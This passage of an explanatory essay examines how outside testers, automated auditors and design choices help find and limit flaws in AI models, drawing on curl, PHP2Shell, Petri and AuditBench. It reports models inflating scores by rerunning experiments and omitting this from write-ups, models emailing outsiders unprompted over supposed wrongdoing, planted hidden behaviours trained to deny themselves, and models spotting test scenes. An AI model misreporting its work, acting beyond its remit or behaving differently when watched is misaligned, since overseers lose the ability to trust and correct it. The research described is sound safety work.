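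What they learn will depend partly on whether employees feel safe talking to them. On 1 October, about six weeks before announcing the four organisations, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broke "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

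Any company would object to staff passing on secrets without permission, and it is unclear from the statement whether the information concerned a safety problem. The new programme gives employees an approved way to talk, but Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

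## What does wider scrutiny cost, and would open weights help?

Every outsider who reports a flaw gives a lab's staff more work. Somebody has to read the report, decide whether the problem is real, reproduce it, fix it and check the fix. Outsiders can help with some of this, but only the lab can change its own model, so a lab that invites ten times as many testers may have to hire more staff.

### From report to repair

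Security teams call the first part of this work triage, which means sorting reports into real, duplicate, urgent and worthless. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has many billions of installations. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), he describes how its security team handles reports. Each report arrives in private, and several members of the team analyse it, which takes hours to days. They dismiss most reports and move some to the public list of ordinary bugs. If a report describes a real vulnerability, they work with the reporter to find what triggers it, agree how severe it is and write a first repair. In September 2025 the team had seven people and was getting three or four reports a week.

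Suppose five people at an AI lab handle outside reports, each working 40 hours a week. They need four hours to sort and reproduce a report, and ten more to fix a real flaw and check the fix. They take reports in the order they arrive. The table compares an ordinary week with two kinds of flood.

| | Ordinary week | Ten times as many reports, mostly worthless | Ten times as many reports, half of them real |
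|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Real flaws among them | 8 (40%) | 10 (5%) | 100 (50%) |
| Hours needed to deal with everything | 160 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Hours available | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Flaws repaired | 8 | about 2 | about 11 |
| Real flaws left waiting | 0 | about 8 | about 89 |

When most of the reports are worthless, outsiders report two more real flaws than in an ordinary week, but the team repairs six fewer. The team gets through about 44 of the 200 reports, and only about two of those describe real flaws. The lab would need 23 people to keep up.

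It could also use a program to filter the reports. If the program discarded 90% of the worthless ones and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones, 28 reports would remain, nine of them real. Five people could just about handle those, and they would repair more flaws than before the number of reports rose. But the filter's mistakes probably wouldn't be random. It may be most likely to discard reports of rare failures, because a report about pounds, kilograms and a little-used language looks stranger than one about a familiar jailbreak.

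### The flood at curl

The curl project has had both kinds of flood within about a year, starting with the worthless reports. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg examined one that an AI had written. The report was confident and very polite, but it described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened, and it included invented output from a debugging tool.

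LWN, a news site about free software, describes what he tried. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bounties.

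The reports then got much better, and far more of them came in. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) objects to people who tell him to ignore AI "slop". He calls the reports "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy", and says that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave users exposed. He has only praise for the engineers at the security company Aisle, who used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that curl has published, more than any other group or person ever had (*A curl audit by Aisle*, 2026).

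By 9 October, curl had a record 24 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to Stenberg's weekly newsletter. His 24 October newsletter said he was getting about ten new reports a day and had 13 more confirmed vulnerabilities. On 5 November, a single automated email from Anthropic announced 45 more. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), he explains that curl had signed up for a free service in which Anthropic scans important public code. Anthropic rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the other 44 as low, and also reported 23 ordinary bugs.

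Ten reports a day is about 20 times the rate of September 2025. At four hours each, they would occupy seven people full time. Stenberg also finds that good reports take longer to handle than bad ones, presumably because a convincing claim needs a careful answer. He thinks AI tools are great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether an attacker could exploit them. People running the same tools report the same bugs, and few of them supply a fix, although Anthropic's scanner often suggests one. He adds that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a bug. A lab that had to retrain a model to fix a failure would need longer.

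Ending the bounty may have discouraged some people who were sending in nonsense for money, and it evidently didn't stop people from looking. But AI models were also improving during those months, so it's hard to say how much ending it helped.

Other projects have similar trouble. Alexandre Daubois, who sorts security reports for the programming language PHP, wrote in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) that his team had published 15 vulnerabilities since 1 July and closed 106 reports as harmless, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, but still had a backlog. Ruling out a crash that an AI hallucinated takes the team as long as confirming a real one. The team uses AI to check claims and to group reports with the same cause, but a person makes every decision.

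*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that language models have made outsiders' reports less valuable. Valsorda used to lead security for the programming language Go, and he told new colleagues that they owed prompt answers to anyone who reported a vulnerability, because the reporter was giving them rare insight and keeping it secret. Now anyone, including attackers, can get similar insight from a language model. He thinks the scarce resource is the ability to tell which findings are real, and that outsiders can't help much with that unless the project already trusts them.

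Even so, since 26 October Stenberg's curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, and that the main developers were close to the limit of what they could manage. Attackers can read the public reports too, so curl still handles the worst vulnerabilities in private.

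A lab could copy this for flaws that are useless to an attacker. If it published the report about the baby's fever medicine, nurses and doctors could confirm the error and look for related ones, and parents would have a warning in the meantime.

### The PHP leak

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers fixed two vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server. The vulnerabilities had been in the language for more than a decade. The nonprofit PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts their history frankly.

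A developer noticed the first signs of one vulnerability in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking existing websites or add-ons, and the team made decisions by consensus. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". More testers would not have helped much at that stage, because the team already knew about the problem and couldn't agree on what to do.

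On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began another audit, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. As with Heartbleed, two teams found a years-old flaw at almost the same time. Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI, so the two teams may have had similar tools.

The repair changed 390 files (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). The foundation gave it in advance to large hosting companies and software distributors, who agreed to keep quiet until Thursday 22 October. The secret held until Tuesday 20 October, when an anonymous post with screenshots appeared on a web forum and a security company publicly confirmed that the vulnerabilities were real. Calif had also published a video of its attack by mistake (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review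 of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP released the repair a day early, 71 days after Calif's report.

A few hours can matter in such a case. The software distributor Chainguard shipped the repaired version to its own customers early on the Wednesday, before the official release. The foundation complained that attackers could study the repair to find the vulnerability while everyone else waited. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that there were already reports of attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thinks those reports don't hold up and that Lorenc made the wrong decision.

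However, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, and Amazon also saw some exploitation before the release. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says those attackers had either stolen the details or found the vulnerabilities themselves. If so, secrecy was protecting websites from most attackers but not from the most skilled.

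Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they installed the fix. Attempts to break in became widespread soon after the release, but the mass break-ins that Whittaker and many others expected did not follow. About a week later, the security commentator Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers but had seen no evidence of a real breach, and the attack programs circulating in public didn't seem to work. Calif and another company had working versions but kept them private. Whittaker and Sanabria both partly credited luck, because the vulnerabilities were very hard to exploit.

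Many servers will stay vulnerable. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that PHP's developers no longer repair. The networking company Cisco estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get the repair.

Publication also helped the defenders. The PHP developer Sebastian Bergmann turned what the two vulnerabilities had in common into a rule that a program could check. Two weeks after the release, the program pointed him to another critical vulnerability, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. PHP's developers fixed it on 19 November, the day he published *The wrong crash* (2026). An attacker could have used the same pattern to look for it.

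### Flaws too dangerous to publish

Someone who discovers a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons faces much the same problem as Calif did. The lab needs to know, and so do others whose models may share the flaw, but each additional organisation told might leak the secret. If 40 organisations know it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. With five organisations, the chance is about 5%, so a short list of labs could probably manage a disclosure more safely than PHP's long list of hosts and distributors.

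Unlike PHP's developers, a lab that runs its model only on its own servers can also change the model or add a filter for every user at once, and no old copies stay in use elsewhere. But if somebody has already obtained working weapon instructions, the repair comes too late. PHP's users could at least protect themselves by taking a website offline for a day.

Safeguards against hacking are a related case. Labs train their models to refuse to help with attacks, and the experience of curl and PHP suggests how many vulnerabilities a model could find if it stopped refusing. An attacker whose jailbreak worked for only a weekend could use it to collect vulnerabilities in other people's software, and those would still be useful long after the lab fixed the jailbreak.

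A lab also can't ask the public to help check reports of biology jailbreaks, as curl now does for minor vulnerabilities. Someone has to produce the forbidden answer and judge whether it would work, and there are few specialists whom the lab trusts with that answer. It would therefore take fewer of these reports than of almost any other kind to overwhelm the team, and an important one might sit unread for weeks.

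### The case for open weights

Publishing a model's weights would allow the widest possible scrutiny, because anyone could download, run and alter the model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early case for this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which argued against proposals to license the development of powerful models.

He distinguishes using a service like ChatGPT, which gives only limited access to the model, from having the weights, which lets someone retrain it and study its internal activity. He thinks that if only a few companies have the weights, they will gain enormous power, and others will try to get the weights by bribery, blackmail or theft. Restrictions would then keep out everyone except the most determined people. He points out that most people do not want to hurt anyone, and he would rather let the world's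 experts in security and biological weapons study the models and share what they learn, as has happened in cybersecurity.

Some research does need weights. Angell and colleagues' estimates of very rare harmful answers, for example, depended on altering the models' internal activity. A researcher with her own copy can also run 5,000 strange requests without losing her account. Because the copy doesn't change, anyone who doubts her result can repeat the experiment on the identical model years later, while a lab may replace its model within two months.

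Open weights are harder to inspect than public code. A programmer who reads curl's code can point to the faulty line, but nobody can look through a trillion weights and pick out the ones that make a model confuse pounds with kilograms. At one byte each, those weights would also take up a terabyte of memory, so most volunteers would have to rent expensive machines. Open weights would let skilled researchers use more methods, but they would probably add few testers like the nurse, who needs only a chat window and someone at the company to read her report.

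### What a lab cannot take back

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accept that publishing code has made ordinary software better and safer, but they expect the balance of benefits to risks to be worse for very capable AI models.

Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards or retrain the model to be better at something dangerous, and in 2023 Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prevent this. If the model turns out to have a serious flaw, the developer can publish a better version but can't withdraw the old one or make anyone switch, and people who want to misuse the flaw have a reason to keep the old version. Judging by the PHP figures, fixes spread slowly even among people who want to be safe.

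Hunting for jailbreaks in an open model does little to stop a determined attacker. Even if outsiders found every odd series of requests that produced weapon instructions, and the developer fixed them all, the attacker could still train the refusals away. Wide scrutiny of open models is most useful for unintended harm, which bounties mostly exclude. For example, a company that builds a medical chatbot on an open model wants the doses to be right and will probably install a correction if it hears of one.

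Seger and colleagues recommended assessing the risks of each model before release, including what someone could do by retraining it, rather than keeping every model closed. They thought some models might be too dangerous to publish at first but become safe later, once society had better defences. In their view, the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to make the most extreme harms possible. Models have since become much better at hacking, one of the abilities that worried Seger and colleagues.

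Open models have improved as well. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best one, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

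So outsiders who rely on open weights are studying models from other companies that are roughly comparable to last summer's or last autumn's closed models. What they find may not apply to the newest closed models, just as the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL in Gray Swan's contest failed against Claude Opus 4.5. But a flaw that comes from a common training method could well appear in both open and closed models, and a researcher who finds it in an open model can tell the other labs where to look.

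Keeping weights secret can give defenders useful time even if open models are only months behind, though Howard's supporters can argue that so short a lead achieves little. PHP was repaired 71 days after a working attack existed. A lead of six or seven months would have covered that and left about four more months for people to install the repair.

### Between open and closed

Labs can give outsiders some of the benefits of open weights without publishing the weights. Seger and colleagues recommend structured access, in which researchers work with a closed model on terms the company controls. A lab could let them retrain a copy on its servers, see the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, or examine its internal activity. Outside researchers found emergent misalignment through a retraining service of this kind, so even partial access can reveal something the staff had missed.

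The arrangement is meant to let the company cut off a researcher who misuses such access, but the company can also cut off one who embarrasses it, and it can watch what she is doing. A safe harbour would help only if it protected her access as well. Researchers would also need the company to keep old versions of the model available, or nobody could repeat their experiments.

A developer could also stage the release, first offering the model as a service, collecting reports and repairing what it can, and publishing the weights only later. With a new version every two months, a six-month wait would leave researchers three versions behind, though they could still learn about flaws that persist across versions. The bigger weakness is that tests of the service can't cover everything people will do to the model once they have the weights. Seger and colleagues warn that later retraining can change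 the model's behaviour in ways no one could have tested beforehand.

Some companies already give vetted users access to models that are good at hacking. OpenAI restricts its most capable security tool, Daybreak Red, to approved defenders, and the PHP team uses it to check whether reported attacks work. The team also had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Daubois writes that this came mostly through contacts at Alpha-Omega, an organisation that supports the security of public software. A small project without such contacts might not have got access, even though attackers could be just as interested in its code.

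Anthropic's scanning service partly solves this, because a project can enrol without access to the model. One of curl's developers signed the project up with a public request at the end of October, and the 45 findings arrived within days. Stenberg reasoned that somebody else would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately if curl had not asked for them.

For dangerous flaws in AI models, vetted access seems the best option because it brings in new people without making their findings public. Open weights make more sense for models that could do little extra harm without their safeguards. Either way, the lab needs enough staff time to handle the reports. If it admitted 100 vetted researchers, each sent in two reports a month and half of the reports described real flaws, the five people in the earlier example would have about 410 hours of work a week but only 200 hours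 available.

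## Can automated testing or safer design make up for too few testers?

A lab that can't hire thousands of testers can use AI models to do much of the testing, or it can design its products so that undiscovered flaws do little harm.

### How an automated audit works

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free program in which AI models test other AI models. A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a situation to try. A model called the auditor simulates the situation by playing the user, making up emails and documents, and inventing results whenever the target (the model under test) uses a tool. If the conversation isn't revealing anything useful, the auditor can rewind it and try something else. Another model, the judge, scores each conversation for faults such as deception and flattery, and people read the worst ones.

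A nurse worried about wrong doses could write a seed herself. She might ask the auditor to play a parent who writes in Yoruba, states a baby's weight in pounds, and asks how much fever medicine to give. A lab could then run her scene in 50 languages with a dozen medicines, for a total of 600 conversations, without taking much of anyone's time.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds, and reported that testing a new idea took only minutes of hands-on work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Two auditors, one made by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, ran every seed once on each target, producing 362 conversations per target. Three judges from three companies scored every conversation, for 1,086 scores per target. Anthropic says it has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

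Automated auditors make it easy to change one detail of a scene at a time. In Petri's first trial, some models playing office assistants found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic reran the scenes with one element removed at a time and found that models did this less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or when the company's leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing. Some models even tried to report a company for something harmless, putting sugar in candy.

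Petri's judge scores flattery, so a Petri audit might well have caught the ChatGPT update of April 2025. But Petri came out after that update, when researchers already knew to look for flattery.

### How many planted flaws do machines find?

Nobody knows how many flaws a real model has, so researchers test an automated auditor by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. Anthropic did this in July 2025 with an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations at once. In the same project, an investigator agent tried to work out one model's hidden goal. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a researcher instead names one behaviour, and a program invents scenes to measure how often and how badly a model shows it.

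In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They planted 14 odd behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of an open model. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. An investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if at least one was correct. They ran 13 versions of the investigator 16 times each on every model, for a total of nearly 12,000 investigations.

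| Test | What the machine had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | Find planted behaviours through conversation | 7 of 10 found |
| Anthropic's investigator agent | Work out one model's hidden goal | 13% of attempts alone, 42% with pooled findings |
| Bloom, by Gupta and colleagues | Measure a behaviour that researchers had named | 9 of 10 altered models told apart from ordinary ones |
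| AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues | Name the planted behaviour in ten guesses | 35.5% by chatting alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

The investigator's two percentages come from AIChief's *Anthropic deploys AI agents to audit AI models for safety*, and Bloom's result comes from Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*. Seven out of ten comes from a small sample, so the true rate could be from about 35% to 93%.

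Bloom probably did so well because researchers had told it what to look for. Its one apparent failure involved a model altered to promote itself. When people read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often, so Bloom had measured correctly and the researchers had been wrong about the ordinary model.

Human teams had earlier examined the same model as the investigator agent, which allows a rough comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the model's hidden goal. Four teams are too few for a reliable percentage, and AI models have improved a lot since July 2025, but people were clearly ahead in 2025. Four independent investigators, each with a 13% chance of success, would together have had a 43% chance. If Anthropic pooled the findings of many more than four to get 42%, most of the extra investigators were repeating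 the others' work.

In AuditBench, as with the railway students, a new method helped more than extra effort with the old one. One of the models argued against regulating AI, but only when someone brought up a specific law. The basic investigator discovered this in one run out of 16, and at that rate it would have had a less than even chance of finding the behavior again in ten more runs. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator a tool that used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, it succeeded in 15 runs out of 16.

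On the hardest models, though, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made it worse. These models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. Investigators identified the behaviour only 22.2% of the time on average. A newer investigator would presumably do better than Haiku, which is more than a year old. But real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, because deliberate training can leave traces that a naturally occurring problem wouldn't, as Sheshadri and colleagues note.

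### What machine testers overlook

An auditor explores the situations that its seeds describe, and Petri's original seeds were mostly about dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether summaries of Petri's conversations would help their investigator. The summaries helped it recognise models that gave in to users who were wrong, and it succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But for models that withheld information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 runs to 37. It had spent its time on Petri's leads and asked fewer questions of its own.

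Anthropic reports that most of the work of writing new seeds is thinking up a wide range of situations. Petri gained 70 seeds in three months. Machines can run each one thousands of times, but somebody still has to think of details like the baby, the language and the pounds. Anthropic invites outsiders to contribute seeds, which may be one of the easiest ways for a nurse to improve a lab's coverage.

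Sometimes a target's own output can suggest what to test. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The basic investigator rarely noticed because it had no reason to claim to be an Anthropic researcher. Sheshadri and colleagues then had the target write the user's side of conversations as well as its own. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples had been full of them, and the investigator followed that clue. The dosing error would leave no such clue, because it comes from something missing from the training text.

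If the judge has the same gap in its training, it won't catch the mistake. A judge that also mistakes pounds for kilograms will calculate the same dangerous dose and approve it. Using judges from three companies should catch some of these mistakes, but the companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a language that is scarce in one company's training data is probably scarce in the others' too.

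*ANCHOR* (2026), a study of AI agents and serious misuse, found that existing automated auditors either refused to play a malicious user or failed to get the agents they were testing to do harmful work. As a result, the agents looked safer than they were.

Models also detect when a scene is artificial. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a program that sends back any auditor message that seems implausible for a rewrite, and it made the seeds more lifelike. Mentions of being tested then fell by about half in Claude models' responses. But the temptations had become so subtle that some targets didn't detect them, which can look like good behaviour in the scores. In a separate study of coding scenes, Anthropic had a judge pick the more realistic of two records, one from an audit and one from real use. The judge picked the audit 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% when the auditor had real code and tools.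 If the records had been indistinguishable, it would have picked the audit about 50% of the time.

Human testers and automated programs miss different attacks. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss strange strings of text that work very well as attacks, which programs find by working on a model's internals. But people thought of rewording a request in the past tense and spreading it over several messages, which automated methods had not done on their own. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that programs had higher success rates than people on most of a set of hacking challenges, especially those that required systematic searching. People sometimes did better when a challenge needed a new idea.

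Comparisons between human testers and automated programs are rarely fair. Nasr and colleagues point out that open contests attract many beginners, so the average entrant is a poor guide to what skilled people can do. Programs also make far more attempts, so their success rate per attempt looks low even when they are cheaper and faster.

### Who checks the results?

Suppose a lab runs a million automated audits and 100 of them contain a serious failure. The judge flags 90 of those, along with 1% of the harmless conversations. People would then have to read 10,089 conversations, fewer than one in 100 of which would contain a serious failure. At five minutes each, the reading would take one person 21 working weeks.

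A second judge with the same accuracy could reread everything the first one flagged. If the two make unrelated mistakes, about 81 real failures and 100 false alarms remain, and reading them takes 15 hours. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, the lab still has 10,089 conversations to read.

A lab has to check its judge models against human opinion to know how often they are wrong, and this takes time too. For Bloom, researchers compared 11 judge models with human labels on 40 conversations. Even a judge that agreed with people on all 40 could still be wrong in about 7% of cases.

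Some of the tools can produce false alarms. One tool in AuditBench altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to misbehaviour they had never learned. The investigator followed up these false confessions, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

AI agents can also misreport their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The better one, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

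Both models inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the luckiest results. If a useless method's scores vary by chance, the best of ten runs will average about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true level. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. If a lab's AI testers write up their audits the same way, a small safety team could spend much of its time checking which findings are real.

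In software, by contrast, AI models have an excellent record. Their findings there are easier to check because an engineer can rerun a crash, whereas confirming a claim about a new training method may take weeks of experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes open-ended research from tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents have made progress.

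Some software flaws are hard to check too. A program with a logic bug runs smoothly but breaks an unwritten rule about what it should do, for example by letting a customer use the same refund twice. Ordinary automated tools rarely detect these bugs because nothing crashes. The wrong dose of fever medicine is a similar problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs and found that the simplest worked best.

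Even with software, people limit the pace. When Anthropic decides whom to contact about its findings, it considers how many reports a project's developers already have. The findings it counts as real include duplicates and problems that developers choose not to fix, and somebody has to read those too.

Automated audits therefore let a few hundred people do a lot more testing, but people still have to supply the ideas and judge the results. A lab with 20 testers might do best to have most of them invent test scenarios and read the conversations, and hardly any type questions into a chatbot.

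### Designs that make flaws matter less

Companies can also make a product safer without finding its flaws, by limiting what it can do. Entrants in Gray Swan's contest found many ways to hijack agents such as email assistants with planted instructions, and there are surely others. But if the assistant can't send messages, no hijacking can make it email your private letters to a stranger. The drawback is that you would have to send your own replies. The company must also block less obvious ways for the text to leak, such as the assistant opening a web address that contains it.

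Another approach is to remove a whole class of errors, so that nobody has to find them one by one. Newer programming languages such as Rust do this in almost all code for the two kinds of memory error behind many of Chromium's vulnerabilities. The compiler rejects some of these mistakes, and the running program stops safely when it reaches the others.

A chatbot company could do something similar with medicine by passing dose questions to a small calculator that makes the parent choose pounds or kilograms and never returns more than the safe maximum. This would prevent the error in every language, including the ones nobody tested. But the model would still have to recognise that the parent was asking about a dose, and there are thousands of other subjects on which a wrong answer can hurt someone.

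Companies can put several layers of protection around a model as well. Suppose it has learned to refuse harmful requests, a filter checks what users type, and another filter checks what the model writes. Each layer misses 10% of harmful requests. If they miss independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of the harmful requests are in a language that none of the three layers handles well, and that all of these get through. Each layer can still miss 10% overall if it misses about 5.3% of the rest. Testing each layer separately would give the same results as before, but together the layers let through 50 times as many harmful requests.

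| How the layers fail | Missed by each layer | Missed by all three | Getting through, per million harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 5% of requests defeat every layer, the rest independently | 10% | 5.0% | about 50,000 |
| All on the same requests | 10% | 10% | 100,000 |

A lab can find out which row describes its layers by sending the same 10,000 attacks through each layer separately and comparing the lists of misses. Independent layers would share about ten misses, and the layers in the second row would share about 500. Machine testers suit this task because the lab already has the attacks and only needs to count the shared misses.

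Attackers look for weaknesses that the layers share. A universal jailbreak is roughly a way of wording requests that defeats every layer. Even if the layers are independent, someone who can make 1,000 different attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. So the company also has to notice repeated failed attempts and close the account.

### What a proof can rule out

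Testing shows only that a program handled the inputs somebody tried, and trying every input is impractical even when the inputs are small. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible files of ten bytes, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need 38 million years to get through them. A formal proof, whose steps a computer checks, can show that the program handles every possible input.

Experts used to need years to write such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude wrote them for 123 widely used software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

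The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge amounts of junk data to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, and a program called Rocq checked it. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. In the process, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

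Nobody has to read those 180 million lines, because the checker rejects any proof with a faulty step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models, since it doesn't matter if they write nonsense before producing a valid one. Epoch's researchers had no such checker for the claims about new training methods.

The proofs cover only 239 ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of one kind of chip, RISC-V, with a fixed amount of memory. EconoTimes notes that they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries, and OpenNET lists problems they don't cover, such as programs doing several things at once and faulty hardware. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that goes beyond some of these limits. It covers a complete Linux program on x86, a family of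 chips far more common in PCs and servers.

A proof also depends on the software underneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a data compression program with a proof in Lean, another proof language, revealed a memory error in Lean's own supporting code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about the technique but doesn't feel confident in a system just because someone has called it formally verified.

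*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the hard part is now the specification, the exact statement of what a program should do. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote a program that runs part of the Python language and proved that it followed a formal description of Python. The description could still have been wrong, so the researchers also had to test the program, running 1.7 million random programs on both it and the standard version of Python. The results differed in 0.05% of cases, or about 850, all of them known oddities.

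It's easy to specify that a program never crashes, but specifying that a chatbot never gives dangerous medical advice would require an exact definition of dangerous advice for every patient, drug and phrasing, which nobody has. Labs therefore can't yet prove anything of that kind about what a large language model will write, though they can prove things about the ordinary software around it. For the dose calculator, Claude could probably prove that no combination of weight and unit produces more than the maximum dose, but not that the parent had read the scales correctly.

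In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, hopes that software security will stop depending on racing to patch the next vulnerability. That would be a huge relief for projects like curl, but the labs will have to keep patching their models.

### When repair comes too late

Repairing failures quickly also protects the public. If the dosing error occurs in four of every million conversations, and the public holds a billion conversations a day, there will be 4,000 wrong doses daily. If one parent in 1,000 reports the mistake, the company gets four reports a day, and someone watching for patterns might notice within a week. Cutting the time to a repair from ten days to five would prevent 20,000 wrong doses, and the company could do that by hiring people to read reports, without adding testers.

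This works because each wrong dose hurts one child and the company learns from the early cases. But working instructions for a biological weapon could kill a great many people the first time someone used them, however quickly the company fixed the flaw.

For failures like that, the layers together have to stop every attempt. If one conversation in a million is an attempt to get such instructions, a billion conversations a day include 1,000 attempts, and three independent layers that each miss 10% would let through an average of one a day. To expect fewer than one in ten years to get through, the company would need seven such layers, and it would be very hard to find seven with no weakness in common.

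A lab could instead leave the most dangerous material out of the training text, so that a jailbroken model has less of it to reveal. That would make the model less useful to people developing vaccines, and an agent with internet access might be able to look up some of what was left out.
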